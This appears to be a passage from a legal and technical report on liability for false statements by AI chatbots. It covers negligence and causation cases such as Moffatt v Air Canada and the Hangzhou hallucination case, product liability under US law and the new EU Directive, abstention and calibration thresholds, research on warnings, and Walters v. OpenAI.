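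It can also be hard to decide whose statement a chatbot's answer is. The UK drafters think the statement usually belongs to the business the chatbot represents, not to the developer. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, they would look for carelessness in the decisions about design, testing and deployment that allowed the false answer. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without knowledge or belief about its contents, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. But a provider that disclaims the answers may still have implied something about how it tested the tool, and A&O Shearman notes that it could be liable if that was untrue.

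In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had told a customer to buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the airline's website explained that this was not allowed, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It also rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded damages of about C$650.

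English customers can sometimes claim without proving carelessness. If the bank's chatbot in the earlier example wrongly says that a fund charges 0.2% a year, and the customer then buys the fund from the bank, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 requires the bank to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the figure. The obvious evidence would be a record of how it tested the chatbot against the current prospectus. Deceit is much harder to establish because a human being must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about whether it was true. A bank that discovered the error and left the chatbot running would be at greater risk of liability for deceit.

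### How much care is enough

Professionals meet the legal standard if they act as a reasonable body of their profession would have acted, so the standard changes as the profession's practices change. Deka Chambers expects courts to judge conduct against expert evidence and industry guidance. Courts will often need to know which system the defendant used, how carefully the defendant chose and tested it, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

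The drafters say a lawyer may be negligent for using a system on client work without investigating it, not understanding it well enough, or handing over its output without review. Putting confidential information into an insecure system and using AI to estimate a client's chances in court without telling the client are also likely breaches. Telling the client would not excuse careless work.

A professional could also be negligent for *not* using AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the drafters' examples of a radiologist who does not use a highly effective, reasonably priced system for finding tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large volume of similar transactions. Both systems find things for a person to examine. It would be much harder to criticise a doctor who refused to let a chatbot calculate doses, unless good tests had shown that patients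 were safer when the doctor used it.

American lawyers sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it makes sense to compare the cost with the *reduction* in expected loss.

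Suppose a company's system gives 10,000 answers a month. In 2% of them there is a material unsupported claim, and 5% of those claims cause a loss, which averages $4,000. The expected loss is:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $4,000 = $40,000 a month

A check that costs $5,000 a month and removes 70% of an expected $40,000 in monthly losses saves $28,000, so a company that skips it looks careless. This conclusion does not depend on an exact error rate, because the check saves more than it costs whenever the rate is above about 0.36%. A second $5,000 check would be harder to justify, because it would have to remove about 42% of the remaining $12,000 in expected losses to break even.

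The 5% is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, because a company can measure unsupported claims with the methods in the last section but rarely learns what customers did with the answers. The average also doesn't show how serious the worst cases are. Ten losses of $4,000 produce the same expected loss as a 1% chance of a $4 million injury, but few people would consider them equivalent. Errors may also occur together, as when a bank forgets to replace an old fee schedule and its chatbot misquotes the fee to everyone who asks. Besides costing $5,000, the check may cause delays or block correct answers.

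The formula also can't establish that the company owed anyone a duty, because it counts every loss, including purely financial losses that victims could never recover in court. American judges refer to the formula far more often than they put numbers into it, and English judges weigh similar considerations without it. It is most useful inside a company, for recording why someone accepted or rejected a safeguard.

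### When someone else should have caught the error

Claimants normally have to show that the loss would not have happened *but for* the breach. If a doctor would have prescribed the same wrong dose from memory, the chatbot's answer made no difference. If the doctor relied on the answer, the developer may argue that the doctor's failure to check it was the real cause of the injury.

That argument seldom clears the developer completely. A second person's carelessness does not usually break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable, and a company that sells a drafting tool as a way to save time can expect some busy people to skim its output. For cases in which a doctor stands between supplier and patient, the drafters cite *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a breast implant maker liable for not adequately warning the surgeon about ruptures. The maker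 could not escape liability by arguing that the surgeon might not have passed the warning on. The AI's autonomy is unlikely to break the chain either. Deka Chambers reports that the drafters compare an AI system with a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually relieve a careless adult of responsibility.

Courts can then divide the cost between those at fault. Suppose a wrong dose causes £100,000 of harm, and a court finds the hospital 70% responsible and the developer 30%. In England the patient can usually recover the whole sum from either of them. If the hospital pays, it can claim £30,000 from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but it gets nothing if the developer is insolvent. In many American states each defendant would owe only its own share, so the patient would lose the £30,000 if the developer were insolvent.

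The person harmed may be partly at fault. Mishcon de Reya gives the drafters' example of someone who follows an AI system's driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A court would probably reduce that person's damages. Ordinary consumers are less likely than businesses to have their damages reduced for this reason, according to Mills & Reeve. For financial loss, people who were careless in relying on false information recover nothing under section 552A of the Restatement, although some states now reduce the award instead.

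If a clinic did not keep the draft that its AI scribe produced, the patient may be unable to show whether the software or the doctor introduced an error. English judges can treat the claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's own breach caused the gap in the records. The drafters suggest doing so where a developer should have recorded certain inputs, or where a professional should have written down why an output seemed reliable.

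Experiments can fill some gaps in the evidence. An expert might put the original question to the system 100 times, with the check that the defendant should have used. If the false statement gets through in only 20 runs, the check would probably have prevented the harm. If it gets through in 60, the claimant fails the ordinary test for causation, because the check would probably have made no difference. The experiment is less reliable the more the tested system differs from the original, so it helps if the deployer has kept the model version, instructions and retrieved documents.

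English courts have sometimes relaxed the ordinary test of causation. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not identify whose fibres had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. The drafters think courts could extend that reasoning to an AI system whose workings nobody can reconstruct. But A&O Shearman notes that no court has applied it outside personal injury, so it is of little help to a bank customer who has lost money. Another exception, *material contribution to damage*, may apply when several parties' breaches combine to cause one harm and no single breach was necessary or sufficient. An example might be a wrong dose that a developer, a hospital and a pharmacist all carelessly failed to catch.

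### The invented campus in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court has applied a similar sequence of tests to an actual hallucination. Zhejiang Legal Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. On 29 June 2025, the app gave a false answer about a college campus that did not exist. It admitted the error only after the user supplied the college's own admissions information, and then suggested suing in Hangzhou. The user sued there, but claimed 9,999 yuan instead of the 100,000 yuan the app had offered.

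Liang dates the dismissal of the claim to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) cites a court announcement of 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect. Neither side appealed.

The court held that the ¥100,000 offer did not bind the company. It reasoned that an AI system cannot legally make a promise or act as a company's agent, and that this company had neither used the app to convey such an offer nor agreed to be bound by what it generated. The court also thought a user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. In *Moffatt*, by contrast, the airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, so customers had much better reason to trust it.

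The user also had to prove fault, because the court treated the app as a service, not a product. One of its reasons was that a provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what a chatbot will write. The provider still had to take reasonable care. It had a strict duty to screen out illegal and harmful content, and it also had to warn users prominently that answers might be wrong and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy.

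The court found the company's precautions sufficient. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, used retrieval, completed the required security filings and had several layers of safeguards. According to CTILS, the court expected the app to be as reliable as the market average. A claimant could presumably show that it wasn't only by testing it against its competitors. The court would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare or psychological counselling, and would expect prominent warnings when users ask professional questions that affect their safety or property.

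The claim would have failed even if the user had proved fault. The user alleged a missed chance to apply to the college, and the cost of checking the information and bringing the case. These losses were purely financial, and the user produced no evidence of them. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected the user's decisions about where to apply. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a court would rule if a patient came to harm by following a chatbot's wrong advice.

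China's Supreme People's Court has since made fault the general rule for AI, in guidance issued on 7 September 2026 (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*). Judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how well they could foresee and control the risk. The guidance is not legislation, but it carries considerable authority with lower courts. The European Union has no equivalent. It dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, so negligence there remains largely a matter for each member state.

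### How contracts and insurance move the loss

A negligence judgment establishes who must pay the person harmed, but contracts often determine who bears the cost in the end. In these contracts, companies in an AI supply chain can promise a level of performance, agree to reimburse each other for certain claims, or limit what they will pay.

Suppose a hospital pays a patient £400,000 after an AI scribe recorded the wrong drug. The hospital's contract limits the scribe company's liability to a year's fees, £50,000, so the hospital bears the other £350,000. The scribe company's own contract with the model developer may exclude any liability for false output. None of these terms reduces the patient's claim, because the patient did not agree to them. English law also prevents a business from excluding liability for negligently causing death or personal injury, and most other exclusions of liability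 for negligence must pass a test of reasonableness or fairness.

Insurance may cover the remaining liability. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers, courts and regulators among those making businesses pay for chatbots' invented answers. Professional indemnity insurance usually covers mistakes that cost a client money, whereas general liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. A bank with only general liability insurance may have no cover for a misquoted fee, whatever the policy's terms on AI.

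Some policies now exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. A broad exclusion may also apply to ordinary human mistakes. If a solicitor's policy excludes every claim "arising out of" the use of AI, the insurer may refuse to pay a claim over an AI-drafted letter that the solicitor approved without reading.

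Many liability policies also exclude obligations that a company has only because it agreed to them in a contract. A vendor that promises to reimburse a hospital for losses from any hallucination, whether or not the vendor was careless, may therefore have to pay from its own funds. A hospital relying on such a promise should ask to see the vendor's insurance policy and financial accounts.

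## When the AI system is treated as a defective product

A patient who sues in negligence has to prove that someone was careless, and the company that built the system usually holds the evidence. Under strict product liability, the patient need only prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The maker can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution and had no contract with the patient. The usual justification is that the maker can spread the cost among its customers. If a dosing tool used by 500 hospitals causes one £2 million injury, its maker can recover the money by charging each hospital £4,000 more.

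### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Epstein Becker Green, a US law firm, describes a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, as when one bottle in a batch has a cracked neck. Copies of a program are normally identical, so these claims will be rare for software, though one might arise if a hospital's server loaded a corrupted drug table. A court would probably treat a hallucinated dose as a design problem, because a model that invents a dose is usually working as its maker built it. A claimant could still argue that each hallucinated dose is a manufacturing defect, because the maker intended the system to give correct doses.

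For a design defect, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the dosing study, for example, Claude's daily meropenem dose was at most half of what the child needed. Dosing software could compare each answer with a reference range for the patient's weight and withhold anything outside it. That check would have stopped this answer at little cost, so a maker that omitted it would struggle to defend the design. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a better defence, because nobody can write a reference range for every question, and refusing to discuss doses would also withhold many correct answers.

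Some states, including California, also let claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v OpenAI* rely on that test, according to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff alleges that the maker knew, or should have known, of a risk and did not adequately disclose it. A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives a nurse very little information about doses for infants. If the developer's own tests showed that one infant dose in 20 was wrong, the nurse could reasonably have expected the developer to disclose that.

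A warning doesn't necessarily excuse a poor design. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) applies this point to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a suit over ChatGPT's legal advice. It argues that ChatGPT was designed to give people tailored legal conclusions, and that OpenAI could not cure that design with terms of service that forbade users to rely on them. The article proposes built-in refusals as the alternative design, but acknowledges that no court has yet applied product liability to generative AI in this way.

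Design and warning claims often depend on what the maker could reasonably have done, so "strict" product liability in the United States is closer to negligence than its name suggests.

### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

Product liability developed for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. The leading American case is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. It feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing knowledge. It also refused to make an exception for books that teach dangerous activities, because it saw no clear way to limit one. The opinion cites similar decisions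 about a nursing textbook with a harmful constipation remedy and a diet book whose reader died.

Courts have treated flight charts as products that can be defective. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a plane crashed while approaching Las Vegas, killing everyone on board (Quimbee, *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co*). The chart's figures were correct, but it showed two views at the same size although one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), the chart omitted the highest hill near the airport and showed a lower one. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the publisher was liable even though the error came from the government procedure that its chart reproduced. The maker of a retrieval tool that repeats an out-of-date drug label could face the same argument.

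The Ninth Circuit explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. It suggested that "[c]omputer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be a product. That remark was not necessary to the decision, so it doesn't bind later courts, and the court was not considering chatbots in 1991.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a result similar to *Winter* in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and its accuracy was not an inherent characteristic of the printed paper. The reader could still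 sue under ordinary national rules on fault.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is more like the book or the chart

A chatbot could easily make the horseradish mistake, as Claude's tenfold error in the hourly meropenem dose suggests. Like the newspaper column, a chatbot's answer is usually prose that the reader can question or ignore. Strict liability might also lead developers to withhold useful health information, much as the *Winter* court feared it would lead authors to stop writing.

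But some of that court's reasoning doesn't fit a chatbot. Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas an AI developer builds the system that composes the answer, and the injured person has no human author to sue instead. The court also refused to require a warning because the publisher would have had to investigate the whole text to know what to warn about. But AI developers already test their systems for false statements, and some publish the results.

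In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), another federal appeals court contrasted mass-produced charts with data supplied through individually tailored services. A chatbot is hard to place in either category because millions of people use the same system but each receives a different answer.

The best comparison probably depends on what the system is doing. Software that takes a child's weight and returns a dose is a technical tool, and a nurse relies on its number much as a pilot relies on a chart. A chatbot's general explanation of how dialysis removes drugs from the blood is closer to a book. When a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot for a dose, the chart is still the better comparison, because the patient wants a number to act on. But a court might be unwilling to distinguish between kinds of answers, just as the Ninth Circuit was unwilling to distinguish between kinds of how-to books.

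### American courts since *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) gave claimants a way around part of this problem. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had had long conversations with the company's chatbot characters, died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way for users to exclude indecent content. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

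That distinction would be harder for a claimant injured by a false statement. A wrong dose is content, so the claimant would have to identify a fault in the system that let it through, such as a missing range check or a failure to decline to answer when a search found nothing. *Garcia* offers some support for this approach, because the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations would not have been possible without the alleged design defects. A defendant would reply that lawyers could describe almost any bad answer as a design defect.

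The ruling only allowed the claims to go forward, and the parties agreed to settle before an appeal court could consider it. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that interim victories like this one may give claimants false hope.

The most notable later result is a social media case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*. A California judge let a jury consider whether features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had harmed a young woman, treating those features as the company's own conduct rather than as content posted by others. The jury found for her on 25 March 2026. The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects courts to examine AI systems feature by feature in a similar way. But the verdict did not concern a false statement, and it may be overturned on appeal.

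The parents in *Raine* plead strict liability against a chatbot directly. Ayanian doubts that courts will accept this, because they have usually treated software as a service. The authority cited for that view is a 1984 California tax case about programs on punch cards, a poor guide to liability for injuries. *Winters v. OpenAI*, the suit over medical advice, may bring the question closer to unsupported claims.

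Outside the United States, the Hangzhou court treated the chatbot in its case as a service, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks pure software probably falls outside the UK's strict liability regime for defective products. The European Union has now chosen a different rule.

### Software under the new EU Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes software a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. As first published, it covered products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A correction changed the date to 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so a system launched on the 9th is covered.

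Older products remain under the previous rules, but a substantial modification counts as a new launch. A chatbot that went online in 2025 could therefore come under the Directive after a major update. Lawyers will probably disagree about whether replacing the underlying model is a substantial modification.

A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can also be liable, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. A business that only uses AI internally doesn't become a manufacturer. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser is still liable for mistakes in the letters under the existing rules.

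The Directive also states that information is not a product. According to the German medical technology association BVMed (2026), Germany's bill made the same distinction by including AI systems but excluding the mere content of digital files, such as e-books. The rules therefore cover software that calculates drug doses but not an e-book that lists them.

A general-purpose chatbot's false answer is a harder case. Developers will probably cite *Krone*, in which bad horseradish advice did not make a printed newspaper defective. The best reply is that the software's purpose is to produce answers, so dangerous answers are a failing of the product itself. The Court of Justice has not yet decided the point.

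An AI system treated as a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, given how the maker presents it and how people will foreseeably use it. One wrong answer doesn't automatically make it defective. People can expect more accuracy from a tool sold for calculating children's doses than from a chatbot sold for writing emails.

### How a claimant can prove a defect

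Suppose a patient is injured after a hospital follows a dosing tool's advice. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, logs and records of earlier complaints. The court can also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith warns that disclosure may extend to messages with in-house lawyers, which many member states do not protect as privileged.

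If the company withholds the relevant technical documents, the court will presume that the product was defective, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU introduces comprehensive digital-era Product Liability Directive*. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe three other presumptions that can help:

- The court may presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. An AI scribe that replaces the prescribed drug with another might qualify. A dose that is slightly too low probably would not.
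- Once the patient has established a defect, the court may presume that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is *likely*. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that the tool recommended the right dose and a nurse typed the wrong one.

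Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise after sale while the product is under their control, including defects caused by updates or by a failure to supply safety updates. This matters for cloud-based AI, which the developer can change at any time. Most states will keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the day, though Finland will not. The defence is unlikely to help developers much with hallucinations, which they have known about for years.

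A manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability under the Directive. Claimants normally have three years to sue after discovering the damage, and liability expires ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Which member states have adopted it

The 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and most were late. Reed Smith surveyed their progress in late summer 2026. Germany then passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. Austria has released a draft, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Other states may also have acted since the survey.

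| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If Spain has not passed a law to implement the Directive, an injured patient there cannot sue a developer under the Directive itself. The patient would have to rely on existing Spanish law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can, or perhaps seek compensation from the state for missing the deadline.

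National laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make it easier to invoke the presumption in technically complex cases, but Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this. Denmark plans to make distributors prove that they were not at fault, which could affect a company that resells another firm's medical AI. Compensation for pain and suffering will depend on national law.

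### Which losses the Directive covers

Under the Directive, individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless the owner used the property exclusively for professional purposes. Claims for lost or corrupted data are limited to data that the person did not use professionally. The Directive drops the previous rules' exclusion of the first €500 of property damage.

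The Directive therefore matters most in medicine. A patient injured by a defective dosing tool can claim for treatment and lost earnings, because those losses follow from a bodily injury. The claim is strongest against the maker of software designed for medical decisions, and less certain against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it excludes most harm from legal and financial errors. It does not bar claims on other grounds. A client who loses a £50,000 claim because an AI tool invented a precedent would have to sue for negligence or breach of contract. So would a customer whose bank's chatbot misquoted a fund's fee, unless consumer or financial rules offered another remedy.

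American product liability generally has a similar limit, which is a serious obstacle to the Stanford article's proposal. Nippon Life, an insurer seeking $10.3 million, has no physical injury.

In Europe, the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

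## Withholding, labelling and correcting doubtful statements

Deployers cannot stop every unsupported claim, but they can decide in advance what their systems do with a statement that may be wrong. The table shows five choices, from strongest to weakest, for a bank chatbot that has found a fund's annual fee in a prospectus that may be out of date.

| Choice | What the customer gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
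| Abstain | "I can't confirm the current fee", with a link to the prospectus page | The system also withholds answers that were right. |
| Human review | A figure that an employee has checked | Staff time and delay, and reviewers miss some errors |
| Source and mark of doubt | "0.2%, according to a prospectus from March 2024 that may be out of date" | The customer has to do the checking. |
| General disclaimer | "0.2%", above a line saying that AI can make mistakes | Almost nothing for the bank, but the customer can't tell which answers to doubt |
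| Correction after notice | "0.2%", until somebody complains | Earlier customers may already have bought the fund. |

**Abstention** is a system's refusal to answer when its confidence, or the support for its answer, falls below a set level. Most companies will want to combine it with some of the other options, because a bank, for example, gains little by treating questions about opening hours and questions about fees the same way.

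### When an answer is worth the risk

The level at which a system should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests of language models that makes this explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level that the test states in advance. If the system's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is:

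*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering at 95% confidence gains half a point on average, and answering at 80% confidence loses one point on average. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 99 at 0.99.

The rule was designed for tests, but a deployer can use the same arithmetic to choose a threshold. If a right answer is worth *G* and a wrong one costs *L*, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If a right answer about a branch's opening hours saves a £2 phone call and a wrong one causes an £8 wasted trip, the chatbot should answer when it is more than 80% sure. If a right drug dose saves £5 of a nurse's time and a wrong one causes £5,000 of harm on average, the threshold is 99.9%. By the rule of three, showing that a system was that reliable would take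 about 3,000 error-free answers, so a hospital might do better to calculate doses with ordinary software.

The rule sets no penalty for saying "I don't know", although withholding an answer often does harm. A patient who gets no answer may ask a less careful chatbot or skip a dose. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and a refusal loses 1, answering is the better choice above 80% confidence, compared with 90% when refusals carry no penalty.

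Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. Its accuracy is 98% on 600 of them, 85% on 200, and 50% on the other 200, and it can correctly identify which group each question belongs to.

| The system answers when its confidence is | Answers given | Wrong answers | Right answers withheld | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 1,000 | 142 | 0 | 716 | −420 |
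| Above 75% | 800 | 42 | 100 | 716 | 380 |
| Above 90% | 600 | 12 | 270 | 576 | 480 |

Raising the threshold from lowest to highest prevents 130 wrong answers but withholds 270 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if the harm and good are equal. At the highest threshold, only 2% of the answers given are wrong, but 400 customers get no answer.

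Systems can avoid some of this loss by giving a partial or less specific answer instead of none. Kalai and colleagues contrast a guess of "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which may be all the evidence supports. Similarly, a legal research tool that finds a limitation period but can't tell whether a court has extended it could report the period and say that it has not confirmed any extension.

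### Whether the system's confidence means anything

A threshold works only if the system's stated confidence is accurate. A system is **calibrated** if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. If a system reports 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time, its answers will pass a 90% threshold. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, it will then lose half a point per answer on average, which is worse than not answering.

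Kalai and colleagues use the term *behavioural calibration* for declining to answer whenever confidence is below the stated target, even as the target changes with the context. Telling a model to do this is not enough. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Newer models may do better on that question, but a deployer should still test whether its own system follows such an instruction.

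One way to estimate confidence, which the three dates also suggest, is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This catches many guesses, but it is less good at catching an error that the system makes every time. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. Similarly, a chatbot that keeps retrieving last year's fee schedule will give the same wrong fee each time, so it will appear confident under this method.

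Developers can also read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible words, or ask the model to state a percentage. Either way, they need to check the figures against expert labels. If experts find 45 errors in 300 answers that the system rated at 95% or more, the deployer should treat that rating as meaning about 85%. The deployer should repeat this check for the questions that matter most, because a system can be well calibrated on drug questions overall but badly overconfident on those about infants.

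Calibration is not enough either. If a system is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A buyer should therefore ask how many errors and how many right answers the system withholds at each threshold, as in the table above.

### Sending doubtful answers to a person

In the example, a threshold of 90% leaves 400 questions unanswered. If the deployer has an employee review the drafts at six minutes each, the work takes 40 hours and, at £40 an hour, costs £1,600. That is about £6 for each of the 270 right answers the review could recover. A hospital would probably pay that for drug doses, but a bank might not for questions about fees that the customer could look up.

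Review also lets some errors through. If the employee catches 80% of the 130 wrong drafts, 26 still reach customers. With the 12 errors in answers the system gave without review, that makes 38, compared with 12 if the system had declined to answer the questions it sent for review. The 26 may also do more harm than the other 12, since customers have good reason to trust a figure that a person has approved.

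Reviewers need the source and enough time to read it. A doctor who reads only the scribe's draft can't tell that nobody mentioned masses during the consultation. It also helps to send reviewers only the few answers that deserve attention, because someone who approves 99 good drafts in a row is likely to read the hundredth less carefully.

### What warnings and citations do to readers

Labelling doubtful answers is useful if it makes people check the ones that are wrong. A general warning that makes people distrust every answer equally is much less useful. If a customer receives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a general warning leads them to reject 20 of the 100 at random, they will on average avoid two errors and lose 18 right answers.

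*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities from images, then saw a model's advice and could change their answers. The researchers tested three ways of making people more careful, including a fixed disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. These reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on advice. In some conditions, people also became more confident after deciding wrongly.

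*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with a large, representative sample of the US population. Links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. Highlighting the system's confidence, whether high or low, made people less willing to trust and share its answers. Readers seem to have taken any mention of uncertainty as a bad sign. If so, confidence labels would not help them tell reliable answers from doubtful ones.

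*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result. In its experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the system also provided sources. The difference may come from the task. Kim's participants had to answer factual questions, which gave them a reason to open a source, while Li and Aral measured how far people trusted what they saw. A lawyer preparing a brief is more like Kim's participants, and a bank customer glancing at a fee is more like Li and Aral's.

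The wording of an answer also affects how much people trust it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without improving the answers. People judged accuracy better when the wording reflected the model's own confidence. Together these experiments support expressing doubt about specific claims and varying it with the evidence. However, they used short tasks with little at stake, and patients or traders who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it.

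Some developers have dropped the general warning. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, found a medical disclaimer in about 26% of models' answers to health questions in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025. The evidence shows that such disclaimers achieve little, so dropping them may not have harmed patients much. However, two defamation cases suggest that it may have deprived developers of a legal defence.

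### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. The suit made no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

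Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots invent things, and had seen several of OpenAI's warnings, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. Within 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

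Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists three grounds, the first being that the output had no defamatory meaning. The test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts, and the judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. She gave heavy weight to the fact that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information", as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

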